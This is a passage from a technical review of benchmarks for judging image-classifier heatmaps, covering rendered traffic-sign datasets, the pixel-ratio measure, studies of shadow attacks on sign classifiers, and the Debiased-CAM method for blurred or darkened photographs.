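| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |

PatternLocal did worse than both Integrated Gradients and the edge filter when all scores were included. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many low scores across the picture inflated its error. When only high scores were included, PatternLocal had the smallest distance error, but Integrated Gradients still placed a much larger share of its importance on the lesions. That share varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of about 43 percentage points. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms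 existing methods on both benchmarks.

PatternLocal also needs representative training images in which the same position shows roughly the same thing. Brain scans come close to this. In ordinary photographs, a given pixel may show a dog's ear in one image and the sky in the next, so its covariance with the output means little. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that the method may break down on such images, which would rule out many of the photographs in which lighting changes are most common.

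### A benchmark that treats the background as irrelevant

*XAI-TRIS* penalises importance on uninformative pixels because its definition of importance excludes them. Domeniconi and colleagues do the same in their 2026 benchmark, although they want heatmaps to reflect the classifier. Each of their pictures shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position are random. The backgrounds come from the same distribution for every class, and the test backgrounds don't appear in training.

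They write that since the background can't predict the class, including it in the attribution is "definitely an error". They add that their classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, which they take as evidence that the shapes drive the decisions.

The paint example satisfies both conditions. The background has the same distribution for A and B, and the classifier is always right, yet it needs the background. Equal backgrounds rule out the background as a clue to the class, and high accuracy on new scenes makes it unlikely that the classifier memorised particular backgrounds, but the background can still be a suppressor when both conditions hold.

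These pictures probably contain no suppressor for light if the software simply draws the shapes over the scenes in random colours, because the shape and its background then share no lighting. A classifier may still need nearby background pixels to find the shape's outline, since an edge is a difference between its two sides. The empty shapes are a clearer problem, because an empty circle differs from a filled one in whether the background is visible inside the outline. If the correct heatmap for an empty circle contains only the outline, a method loses points for marking the interior, even though the interior distinguishes the two classes.

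The benchmark is therefore better at catching some errors than others. A heatmap with most of its importance in a distant corner is suspicious because pixels there probably have little effect on the class score, although a distracting object could affect it. Importance just outside the outline, or within an empty shape, may be accurate. To find out, one could keep the shape fixed, change only those background pixels, and measure how much the class score changes.

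This uncertainty affects the paper's main result. Domeniconi and colleagues used the pictures to test scores meant for judging heatmaps when no correct heatmap is available. One existing score, ROAD, refines pixel flipping. Their own score, ARCC, combines ROAD with a measure of how similar the heatmap stays when it is recomputed on a masked picture, and a term that raises the score of heatmaps that mark little of the picture. ARCC agreed best with the supposedly correct heatmaps.

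Many of the shapes are small, so rewarding heatmaps that mark little of the image fits the assumption that everything outside the shapes should be dark. On FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset that scores explanations partly by removing parts of a bird and measuring the classifier's response, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well. ARCC's advantage over ROAD may therefore depend on how the *Where's Waldo?* benchmark treats the background.

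## Rendered traffic signs with controlled blur, background and light

Pasting shapes onto busy scenes gives an exact outline of each object, but the object and its background are lit separately. A renderer, a program that computes a picture from a three-dimensional model, can light them together and also produce an object mask, a map of which pixels belong to the object. The experimenter can change the blur, the scenery or the position of the sun without changing anything else in the scene. With photographs, someone would have to wait for the light to change and then trace the outline by hand. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher et al., 2024) cites an average of 90 minutes for labelling and checking a single street photograph pixel by pixel.

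### From a drawing of a sign to a picture

Their own dataset contains 105,500 rendered pictures, 500 for each of 211 German traffic signs. They start from a clean drawing of a sign, fade its colours by a random amount and add a random pattern of dirt. A generative network, trained on more than 200 worn signs, turns this template into a realistic weathered surface. The software mounts the sign on a pole and surrounds it with one of 327 environment maps, which are panoramic photographs that serve as both backdrop and light source, so a sign in front of a sunset is also lit by it.

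In three quarters of the scenes, the software adds a tree to cast shadows. Whether a shadow reaches the sign depends on the sun's position. The last steps imitate a camera by adding lens blur, lens flare, noise, motion blur of up to 10 pixels, and errors in exposure and colour balance. The dataset stores each picture with its mask and the randomly chosen values of these settings.

We can learn little about real classifiers from rendered pictures that look artificial, so Sielemann and colleagues compared theirs with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a standard collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. A network trained on the rendered pictures recognised 98.3% of the real signs, compared with 99.9% for one trained on real signs. The gap was wider in the other direction, with the network trained on GTSRB recognising only 87 to 89% of the rendered signs, depending on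 the rendering software.

### The pixel ratio

To turn a heatmap into a number, they use the pixel ratio, the share of the positive importance that falls on the sign:

pixel ratio = sum of positive scores on the sign / sum of positive scores in the whole picture

Suppose a heatmap divides a picture into five regions. Three lie on the sign and score 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and two lie on the background and score 0.2 and −0.1. The pixel ratio uses only the positive scores, which add up to 0.8 on the sign and 1.0 in the whole picture, so the ratio is 0.8.

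Sielemann and colleagues treat a higher pixel ratio as a sign of a better explanation. But a heatmap that gives every pixel the same score has a ratio equal to the share of the picture that the sign covers. If the sign fills 60% of the picture, this uninformative heatmap has a ratio of 0.6. The pixel ratio doesn't correct for area, unlike the relative importance that Clark and colleagues computed for their watermark. Two ratios are therefore comparable only if the signs take up about the same share of their pictures.

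### Motion blur

Sielemann and colleagues demonstrated the measure on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that they trained on real photographs from GTSRB. They rendered three sets of signs that differed in the strength of motion blur and computed the heatmaps with Kernel SHAP. They also calculated a robustness score, based on a series of statistical tests that certify how reliably the network classifies the signs correctly.

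| Motion blur | Pixel ratio | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| High | 0.58 | 0.84 |

They conclude that both the predictions and the explanations get worse as blur increases. The robustness score shows that the classifier made more mistakes, but the fall in the pixel ratio is harder to interpret, because a heatmap can move off the sign and still reflect the classifier's behavior just as accurately.

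Blur smears the numbers on a speed-limit sign, and a classifier that can no longer recognize them may use the background instead. That would be disturbed processing, and a faithful heatmap should then have a lower pixel ratio. But the ratio can also fall when the background contributes no more than before. Suppose the sign contributes 0.74 and the background 0.26 without blur. If blur reduces the sign's contribution to 0.36 and leaves the background's at 0.26, the ratio becomes 0.36 / 0.62 = 0.58, the value for high blur. A developer might conclude that the background's contribution had increased, although only the sign's contribution had changed.

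The measurement can also lower the ratio. The software adds motion blur after rendering the scene, so the mask probably stays sharp while the sign spreads beyond it. If camera movement smears a 50-pixel-wide square sign across 10 pixels, about 5% of the sign's light lands outside the original outline, and for a 25-pixel-wide sign about 10% does. Importance on those pixels counts as background even though the classifier is responding to the sign. Kernel SHAP also estimates its scores from random samples, and its errors scatter small positive scores over the whole picture. If blur shrinks the real contributions but not the errors, the errors make up more of the total and the ratio falls.

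From no blur to high blur, the robustness score fell by 7% and the pixel ratio by 22%. The robustness score depends only on whether the classifier's answers are right, and a classifier can lose a lot of confidence before its answer changes, as Kanamugire and Djoumessi found with blood cells. The larger fall in the pixel ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that blur harmed the heatmaps more than the classifier.

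A renderer could help to separate these explanations. One could keep the blurred sign fixed, change only the background, and measure how much the class score changes at each level of blur. If the score depends more on the background when the sign is blurred, a heatmap that shifts to the background is accurate. This matters for methods such as Debiased-CAM, which recovers the sharp image's heatmap from a blurred image. If the blurred image's heatmap was accurate, restoring the sharp one hides the classifier's greater reliance on the background, unless the classifier recovers as well.

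### Town signs and country signs

Developers often interpret a low pixel ratio as evidence that a classifier has learned a shortcut from the background. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation with the same rendering pipeline. They chose 82 kinds of sign: 25 round, 25 triangular, 25 rectangular and seven of other shapes. For the correlated datasets, they gave each sign the type of background where it is most likely to appear under German traffic rules. Wildlife warnings got rural backgrounds, warnings about children got urban ones, and some signs could have either. For the uncorrelated datasets, they chose the backgrounds at random.

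Each of the two kinds of dataset came in three versions, with the camera viewing the sign head-on, from moderately varied angles, or from widely varied angles. Each of the six resulting datasets had 500 training and 600 test pictures per sign. The original pipeline sometimes put extra signs on the same pole, and the researchers removed these because they could have drawn importance away from the main sign. They trained ResNet50 and two newer convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Small, on each dataset.

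For the heatmaps, every network received the same 16,400 test pictures, which showed signs from the front in their usual surroundings. Differences between the networks' heatmaps therefore can't come from differences in the pictures. These are the average pixel ratios:

| Network, camera angles in training | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated | Kernel SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated | Grad-CAM, correlated |
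|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, frontal | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, high | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, frontal | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, high | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet50, frontal | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
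| ResNet50, medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| ResNet50, high | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

Correlated training lowered the ratio in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and in seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The Kernel SHAP exception was ResNet50 with high camera variation, and the Grad-CAM exceptions were ResNet50 with medium variation and ConvNeXt-Small with frontal pictures. So when the background was correlated with the class, the heatmaps usually shifted towards it, as they should if they reflect what the model learned to use. The range of camera angles had no clear effect.

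The shift is small, though, compared with the importance that the background receives anyway. Even when training backgrounds were random and so unrelated to the class, Kernel SHAP put 26 to 36% of the positive importance outside the sign. ResNet50 had a higher ratio after correlated training than either ConvNeXt had after uncorrelated training. A developer with a single classifier and a ratio of 0.63 therefore can't tell from that number whether the training data linked signs to backgrounds. The amount also depends on the method. For ConvNeXt-Tiny with random frontal backgrounds, Kernel SHAP put 36% of the importance outside the sign and Grad-CAM put 18% there.

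Sielemann and colleagues call the trend significant because the 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP and ±0.0070 for Grad-CAM. These intervals cover only the variation between test pictures. Each ratio comes from a single trained network, and retraining from another random starting point might give a different average. For ConvNeXt-Small with frontal pictures, Grad-CAM shows an effect of 0.04 in the wrong direction, many times the width of the interval. Either correlated training has the opposite effect in this case, or results vary between training runs by more than the intervals cover. Training 25 networks per condition, as Clark and colleagues did, would have helped to tell which.

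### Signs of a single shape

Sielemann and colleagues also trained networks on signs of one shape only and compared them with the networks trained on all 82 signs, using the same test pictures for both. Training on one shape raised the pixel ratio of the Kernel SHAP heatmaps by 0.027 to 0.080, depending on the network and the shape, and raised it most for triangular signs. Even the smallest of these nine increases exceeds the largest effect of correlated backgrounds, which was 0.026.

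Their explanation is that shape helps to tell signs apart when the shapes differ. A network that recognises a triangle can rule out every round sign, but it needs pixels on both sides of the border to find the triangle's edge. If all the signs are triangles, the border doesn't distinguish them and the network can rely on the symbol inside. If this explanation is right, the background matters because it helps the network recognise the sign in the ordinary way, without any shortcut.

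The explanation is plausible, but the networks differed in more than the shape of their signs. The single-shape networks had to distinguish 25 signs instead of 82 and were trained on less than a third as many pictures. Training a network on 25 signs of mixed shapes would show how much of the increase depends on shape.

Among networks trained on all the signs, the ratio was highest for rectangular signs and lowest for triangular ones. For ConvNeXt-Small with random frontal backdrops, it was 0.74 for rectangles, 0.67 for circles and 0.62 for triangles. This could be an effect of area. A rectangle fills its bounding box, a circle fills 79% of it and a triangle 50%, so even a uniform heatmap would produce the same order for signs of similar height and width.

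### How much the scenery helped

All the networks were almost perfect, with average accuracies over three training runs between 99.15% and 99.89% across all training and test sets. After correlated frontal training, ConvNeXt-Small scored 99.89% on signs with their usual backgrounds and 99.80% on signs with random ones, a difference of 0.09 percentage points, or about 44 of 49,200 pictures. But the same network trained on random backgrounds also did worse on the random test set, by 0.05 points. That leaves a drop of 0.04 points, or about 20 pictures, from having learned the correlation.

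Sielemann and colleagues found that correlated training gave significantly better results on correlated test pictures, with p = 0.0001 over 54 pairs of results. This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pairs include two snapshots from each training run and so aren't independent. Still, the direction is consistent, and the small size of the effect makes sense. The face of the sign is nearly always enough to identify it, so a network gains very little from detecting houses behind it. By contrast, removing the link between lightness and class in Clark and colleagues' experiment cut the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.64. The small shift in the traffic-sign heatmaps may accurately reflect a small reliance on the background.

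The accuracies allow a rough check of this. For each network, one can take the accuracy it lost on random backdrops after correlated training and subtract what it lost after uncorrelated training. Averaged over the three ranges of camera angle, the results are:

| Network | Fall in Kernel SHAP ratio | Fall in Grad-CAM ratio | Extra accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
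| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.014 | 0.107 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

ResNet50 lost as much accuracy as ConvNeXt-Small, although its heatmaps barely changed. Sielemann and colleagues take the stable heatmaps to mean that ResNet50 can't extract many useful clues from the background. The accuracies give little support for that interpretation, but a difference of 0.06 points is only about 30 pictures, too few to confirm it or rule it out. A proper comparison of heatmaps with reliance on the background would need a harder task, in which the background has a larger effect on accuracy. Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding rain, fog, and stronger overexposure.

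### The grid and the zero baseline

Part of the importance outside the signs may come from the Kernel SHAP setup, which saved computation by dividing each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of 32-by-32-pixel squares and giving every pixel in a square the same score. A square on the border of a sign contains both sign and background. If 40% of its pixels belong to the sign and the square scores 0.1, the pixel ratio counts 0.06 as importance on the background, even if the classifier used only the part on the sign.

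They repeated the comparison of shapes with grids of 14 by 14 and 28 by 28. The order of the shapes stayed the same, but the ratios fell, even though smaller squares follow the border more closely. A likely reason is that there were too few samples. Kernel SHAP fits one coefficient per square, and the original setting used 1,000 masked pictures for 49 squares. If the finer grids also used 1,000, Kernel SHAP had to estimate 784 coefficients from them for the finest grid, and the estimates would have been much noisier. Noise puts positive scores everywhere, including on the background.

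Sielemann and colleagues filled the hidden squares with a baseline of zero. If zero meant black, dark parts of the picture received little importance, like the black parts of the killer whale. A night sky behind a sign would then raise the pixel ratio and a bright sky would lower it, even if the classifier used neither. Because all the networks received the same pictures, this would mainly affect the overall level of the ratios, but it would matter more in a comparison of day and night scenes.

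Hiding a square also creates new edges. A black square next to the border of a red triangle changes the apparent shape of the sign. If this lowers the class score, Kernel SHAP assigns importance to the background square, even though the black replacement caused the drop.

### Scenery and light vary together

The renderer could have varied the scenery and the light independently, but this experiment did not. An environment map supplies both, so any difference in lighting between town and country maps also becomes a difference between town and country signs. Sielemann and colleagues selected 70 maps of each kind and tried to match the times of day, but fewer night scenes were available for the countryside. They list these properties, among others:

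| Property | Urban maps (of 70) | Nature maps (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 13 | 4 |
| Artificial light | 13 | 1 |
| Overcast | 18 | 11 |
| High contrast | 22 | 32 |

If the software uses every map equally often, 13 of every 17 night pictures (76%) have an urban background. In the correlated datasets, a dimly lit sign is therefore more likely to belong in a town. Location is a confounder, as it was for the dogs photographed outdoors.

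The light also falls on the sign itself, inside the mask. A network could learn that a dim sign face with a street-lamp tint suggests a town sign, and a faithful heatmap would then mark the sign face. The pixel ratio would count this shortcut as attention to the object, so it may understate how much the networks relied on the surroundings. The importance that did move to the background is also ambiguous, because a network could have used the buildings there or just the darkness of the sky.

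Light may also explain some of the background's importance after uncorrelated training. The networks may have used the background as a suppressor, like the grey patch behind the two paints, to correct the sign's colours for the strength of the light.

The rendered night scenes probably make the lighting clue stronger than it would be on a road. Real signs are retroreflective, so they send headlight beams back towards the driver. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this makes them stand out against dark backgrounds. *Synset Signset Germany* does not simulate the effect, so its signs lack this extra brightness at night. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of sign recognition on vehicle hardware, found that most of the losses at night occurred because the system failed to find signs in the dark scene. The classifier, which named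 the cropped signs, was fairly robust to light level.

One remedy would be to select urban and rural maps with the same mix of night, cloud and contrast. Another would be to light the sign with one map and show a different one behind it. This would completely separate the effects of lighting and background, but it would also break the natural link between the light on the sign and the light in the background. A network could then no longer use the background to correct for the light, so the pictures would no longer test the behaviour that a classifier learns from ordinary scenes.

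### What shadows do to sign classifiers

Neither study compares heatmaps for signs with and without the tree's shadow. Other researchers have measured how shadows affect sign classifiers' predictions, with results ranging from almost no effect to almost complete failure.

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added 12 kinds of disturbance at five strengths to pictures of 14 kinds of sign. They trained several simple classifiers, including a small convolutional network, on 7,292 undisturbed photographs and tested them on 3,334 pictures for each kind and strength of disturbance. The shadows were vertical stripes across the whole picture and lowered accuracy only slightly. Darkening the whole picture lowered accuracy by a few percentage points at most, while severe blur reduced it by at least 27% for every classifier.

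They attribute the small effect of darkening to their preprocessing, which rescales every picture before classification. If two pixels have the values 0.8 and 0.2, halving the light gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing each pair by its overall size gives the same result for both. But a shadow over half the sign changes the values 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 to, say, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, and no single division can restore the original pattern. The classifiers' tolerance of stripes must therefore have another cause. The stripes may have been too regular to obscure a symbol. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), a related study of how well programs find signs in street scenes, used a simple periodic pattern because realistic shadows were hard to generate.

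Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026) also reported high accuracy when they reused the dataset in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*. Their network, which had three convolutional layers, recognised 95% of the signs with shadows and 95.6% of the darkened ones, compared with 86.9% of those with lens blur. They give no result for undisturbed pictures, so the effect of the shadows on accuracy is unknown.

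Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, looked for the worst shadow rather than a typical one. They darkened a triangular area of each sign and used a search procedure to move the corners until the classifier misclassified the sign. To choose a realistic darkness, they measured 400 photographs of real shadows, in which the shaded areas were on average 43% as light as the unshaded areas and nearly the same colour. They attacked two networks, one trained on American signs and one on the German signs of GTSRB, both at least 99% accurate without shadows.

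| Lightness remaining in the shadow | American signs misclassified | German signs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 97% |
| 43% | 98% | 90% |
| 70% | 73% | 67% |

The attack also worked outdoors. Zhong and colleagues used a piece of cardboard to shade a 25 mph sign and filmed it while approaching. The classifier misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, and in 96% of them it predicted 35 mph.

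These figures are consistent with those of Temel and colleagues, because a shadow has to fall in the right place to do harm. At 43% lightness, a successful search took about 91 attempts per American sign and 127 per German one. In a simulation of the moving sun, a shadow made the classifier misread a 30 km/h sign for less than three minutes, and it read the sign correctly before and after. Most of the harm may therefore come from a few shadows.

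Training on random shadows helped only partly, raising the share of signs that withstood the attack from 2% to 41% for American signs and from 10% to 26% for German signs, with almost no loss of accuracy on unshaded signs. Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, gave the classifier an edge map along with each picture. Their classifier withstood 78% of the attacks on GTSRB and kept 98% accuracy on ordinary pictures. An edge map preserves the outline of a digit inside the shadow, where local contrast survives, although it also includes the edge of the shadow.

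Newer classifiers are still vulnerable to the shadow attack. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) repeated it on eight networks, three of them transformers, with two collections of signs, and it succeeded on 53 to 94% of the pictures. However, 32 people rated the artificial shadows an average of 1.7 for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.2 for real pictures.

### Heatmaps of shaded signs

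No published study appears to have measured how a shadow changes the pixel ratio, or any similar heatmap score, for a sign classifier. The closest evidence is one example in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*. Without a shadow, the Grad-CAM heatmap of a speed-limit sign was centred on the digit 8. With the adversarial shadow, most of the importance stayed on the relevant area, but some appeared along the edges of the shadow. The paper calls these edges "misleading cues". They misled the classifier, but the heatmap may still be accurate in marking them, since adding the shadow changed the classifier's answer.

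The pixel ratio would not have detected this change. A shadow on a sign lies inside the mask, so importance on its edge counts as importance on the sign. The ratio could rise while the classifier was misreading the shadow as part of a digit. A useful measurement would need a second mask for the shadow. A photograph doesn't provide one, but rendering the same scene with and without the tree would show exactly which pixels the shadow darkens. One could then compare the change in the class score with the change in the heatmap along the shadow's edge and on the symbol.

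## Debiased-CAM and the heatmaps of blurred, recoloured and dark photographs

When poor light or focus moves a heatmap off the object, a developer can try to move it back by retraining the classifier. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) did this with Grad-CAM heatmaps in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*. They also measured how far an ordinary network's heatmaps drift as photographs get blurrier, change colour or darken from day to night.

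### How far the heatmaps drift

They used Inception v3, pretrained on ImageNet, and retrained it for three collections of pictures:

| Pictures | Task | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 13,395 photographs from ImageNet | Name one of 10 objects | Blur |
| NTCIR-12, 44,902 photographs from wearable cameras | Name one of 21 daily activities | Blur, or a shift in colour temperature |
| Transient Attributes, 4,584 photographs of outdoor scenes | Say whether the scene is snowy, sunny, cloudy, or at dawn or dusk | Day to night |

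In a fifth experiment, a network wrote captions for blurred photographs from COCO.

They scaled the pictures to at most 1,000 pixels a side and applied Gaussian blur with a standard deviation σ of up to 32 pixels. At that strength, most of a pixel's light spreads over an area about 130 pixels wide. For the colour shift, they multiplied the red, green and blue channels by different factors to imitate a camera with the wrong white balance. For the change from day to night, they blended two photographs from the same camera position:

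blended picture = (1 − ρ) × day + ρ × night

Light from different sources adds up, so the blend roughly resembles the scene lit by a mix of daylight and street lighting. If the two photographs come from different days, the blend also mixes their weather.

Zhang and colleagues measure the Pearson correlation between the heatmap of the distorted picture and the ordinary network's heatmap of the clean one. The correlation is 1 if the patterns match, even if one heatmap is half as strong everywhere, so it reflects importance that has moved but not evidence that has weakened evenly. They call this measure "CAM faithfulness", after class activation maps, but "similarity" would be a better name. Faithfulness usually means that a heatmap shows what the classifier uses, as in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), and a heatmap can do that while looking nothing like the clean picture's.

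Similarity fell as the distortion increased in all five experiments. The averages appear only as curves, but an earlier version of the work, *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2020), lists how much higher the similarity was for retrained networks. This puts a ceiling on the ordinary network's average. For the blurriest wearable-camera pictures, the best retrained network scored 229% higher, or 3.29 times as high. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the ordinary network averaged at most 1 / 3.29 = 0.30. The same calculation gives these ceilings for the other levels of blur:

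| Blur (σ) | ImageNette | Wearable camera |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The true averages are lower, unless the best retrained network reproduced the clean heatmaps perfectly. Colour shifts changed the heatmaps less than blur did, and orange shifts changed them more than blue ones, probably because orange shifts change the pixel values more. The average for the strongest orange shift is at most 0.86.

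The classifier became less accurate as its heatmaps got worse. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On the blurriest wearable-camera pictures, one retrained network scored 302% higher than the ordinary one, so the ordinary one must have scored 0.25 or less. Heatmaps also stayed closer to those for clean pictures when the network was more confident. We would expect this if blur disturbs the classifier's processing and the heatmap correctly shows the result. Zhang and colleagues agree that the drifted heatmaps of ordinary networks "truly reflect the model reasoning", but they object that such heatmaps conflict with what users expect and can reduce users' trust in the classifier.

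In Debiased-CAM's pilot tests of other distortions, snow, fog and frost changed the heatmaps moderately, noise and compression only a little, and brightness and contrast hardly at all. The paper explains the last result by saying that such edits change pixel values monotonically, so lighter pixels stay lighter. This can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's colour shift also preserves the order of values within each channel and still changed the heatmaps. The result also applies only to Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid hides small changes. Tětková and Hansen found that a brightness edit changed pixel-level gradient heatmaps considerably.

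The ranking of the distortions by their effect on heatmaps doesn't hold for every dataset either. In 2026, Kanamugire and Djoumessi found that severe noise changed the heatmaps of blood cell images substantially, while severe blur changed them comparatively little. One possible reason is that a speck of noise can look like a parasite, whereas recognising an activity from a wearable camera often depends on small objects that blur removes.

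### What fine-tuning repairs

The usual remedy for distorted pictures is fine-tuning, which means training the network further on distorted copies with the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues compared this with their own method, in both cases using networks trained on a random mixture of distortion levels. These are the 2020 figures, as percentage changes from the ordinary network:

| Pictures and distortion | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Similarity, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Debiased-CAM | Similarity, Debiased-CAM |
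|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, σ = 16 | +6 | +6 | +9 | +19 |
| ImageNette, σ = 32 | +29 | +20 | +45 | +63 |
| Wearable, no blur | −10 | −25 | −4 | −14 |
| Wearable, σ = 8 | +1 | −7 | +8 | +16 |
| Wearable, σ = 16 | +22 | +8 | +42 | +56 |
| Wearable, σ = 32 | +140 | +44 | +302 | +181 |
| Wearable, strong orange shift | +1 | −5 | +7 | +6 |
| Wearable, no colour shift | −1 | −16 | +4 | −7 |
| Wearable, strong blue shift | −1 | −12 | +5 | −2 |

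Under strong blur, fine-tuning recovered a good deal of accuracy but less of the heatmap similarity. Under colour shifts, it barely affected accuracy and lowered heatmap similarity at every level of shift. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it significantly degraded the explanations.

The rows without distortion suggest a different interpretation. In those rows, the ordinary network's similarity is exactly 1 because its heatmap is compared with itself, so a fall of 16% means that the fine-tuned network's heatmaps of unaltered photographs had a correlation of 0.84 with the ordinary network's. Fine-tuning had itself changed the heatmaps, and adding a blue shift didn't widen the gap. The experiment needed a second ordinary network, trained on the same clean pictures from another random starting point, to show how much any retraining lowers the similarity.

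### How Debiased-CAM works

The method trains a new network to give a distorted picture the heatmap that the ordinary network gives the clean one. It needs no hand-drawn heatmaps:

1. Take a clean picture with a known label and make a distorted copy, recording the strength of the distortion.
2. Train an ordinary network on the clean pictures and save its Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class of each one.
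3. Train the new network on the distorted copies. For each copy it has to predict the label, match the saved heatmap and, in the versions for several levels, estimate the strength of the distortion.

The network receives the class to be explained as a second input. During training this is the correct class, and afterwards the user chooses it. The loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, adds up the three kinds of error:

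L = L_label + ω₁ × L_heatmap + ω₂ × L_level

L_label is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The other two losses are mean squared errors, weighted by ω₁ and ω₂.

Suppose a photograph shows a man holding a fish, and the clean heatmap has 0.9 on the fish and 0.1 on the man. For the blurred copy, the new network gives "fish" a probability of 0.82, but its heatmap has 0.3 on the fish and 0.7 on the man. The label loss is about 0.2, and the heatmap loss is (0.6² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.36. Fine-tuning would minimize only the label loss. With ω₁ = 1 and the distortion estimate left out, Debiased-CAM minimizes the sum of the two losses, about 0.56, so it keeps changing the network even though the label is already right.

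For this to work, the heatmap error has to reach the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore built the Grad-CAM calculation into the network as extra layers. These layers have no trainable weights, so training can't improve the heatmap by adjusting them. The error passes through them to the convolutional layers and to the fully connected layers that produce the label.

The method has four variants. A single-level network trains on one strength of distortion, while a multi-level network trains on random strengths and also estimates the strength. Each has a multi-task version, with the extra layers, and a single-task version that adds the heatmap error to the classification loss. The multi-level, multi-task version is the most practical because a user rarely knows how blurred a picture will be. On blurred ImageNette pictures, it did only slightly worse than networks trained for the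 exact level, and it outperformed those networks at levels they weren't trained for.

On the blurriest wearable-camera pictures, the single-task, single-level network raised heatmap similarity by 65%, compared with 15% for fine-tuning. This is puzzling because, according to the 2020 version of the paper, the heatmap error in single-task networks has zero gradient with respect to the weights. If so, the error can't influence training, and the network should differ from a fine-tuned one only by chance. Either some of the error did reach the weights, or results vary widely between training runs.

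### How much it helped

Debiased-CAM did better than fine-tuning on both accuracy and similarity in every row of the table. The gains for the wearable camera look very large partly because the ordinary network had almost stopped working. The ImageNette gains at σ = 16 are smaller, and the ordinary network was still fairly good there.

For colour, accuracy rose at all seven temperatures tested, but the multi-level network's similarity rose only for the two strongest orange shifts and fell for the other five. This evidence is weaker than the papers' summary suggests, which reports that debiasing improved both measures compared with the ordinary network. In captioning, similarity rose by 207% at the strongest blur, though every network performed poorly on this task. In the day-to-night experiment, all networks drifted as the pictures darkened, and Debiased-CAM drifted least.

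The accuracy gains are the more impressive result, since training a network to produce similar heatmaps doesn't require it to make better predictions. The clean heatmap seems to help the network find useful regions of a degraded picture, but some of the gain may come from other parts of the training, such as estimating the level of distortion. One could check this by training another network to match heatmaps from the wrong photographs, or a bright spot in the middle of every picture. If accuracy rose just as much, the content of the clean heatmaps would not be the reason for the gain.

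### What people made of the heatmaps

Zhang and colleagues ran two online studies using ImageNette pictures with no blur, weak blur (σ = 16) or strong blur (σ = 32). They compared the clean picture's heatmap, the ordinary network's heatmap of the blurred picture, and the Debiased-CAM heatmap.

In the first study, 32 people each saw ten photographs. On each sharp photograph, they marked the squares of a 5 by 5 grid that mattered most for the label, and then rated all three heatmaps next to the blurred copy. For blurred pictures, the ordinary heatmaps matched people's selections 21 to 44% as well as the clean heatmaps did, while the Debiased-CAM heatmaps matched them 69 to 79% as well. The average ratings out of 10 were 7.8 for the clean heatmaps, 6.0 to 7.2 for Debiased-CAM, and 3.1 to 5.0 for the ordinary ones.

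The second study, with 155 people and 1,085 trials, tested whether the heatmaps helped people check a label. In each trial, a participant saw a picture with its label and one heatmap, and divided a set of balls among ten possible labels to show how likely each was. With weak blur, people chose the wrong label in 18.2% of trials with the ordinary heatmap and 9.5% with Debiased-CAM. The share of balls on the correct label rose from 75.4% to 82.8%. Zhang and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.001 because they made many comparisons, and the p-values reported for these results, 0.0011 and 0.0015, are slightly above it.

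With strong blur, people were right in about 80% of trials, and no heatmap improved this. They still preferred Debiased-CAM:

| Rating before seeing the sharp picture | Ordinary heatmap | Debiased-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (1 to 10), weak blur | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Truthfulness, strong blur | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Helpfulness (−3 to 3), weak blur | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| Helpfulness, strong blur | −0.49 | 0.60 |

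The higher ratings for strong blur should be treated with caution, because people found the heatmaps more truthful and helpful but did not make better decisions. Some commented that they trusted the heatmap blindly because they had nothing else to rely on.

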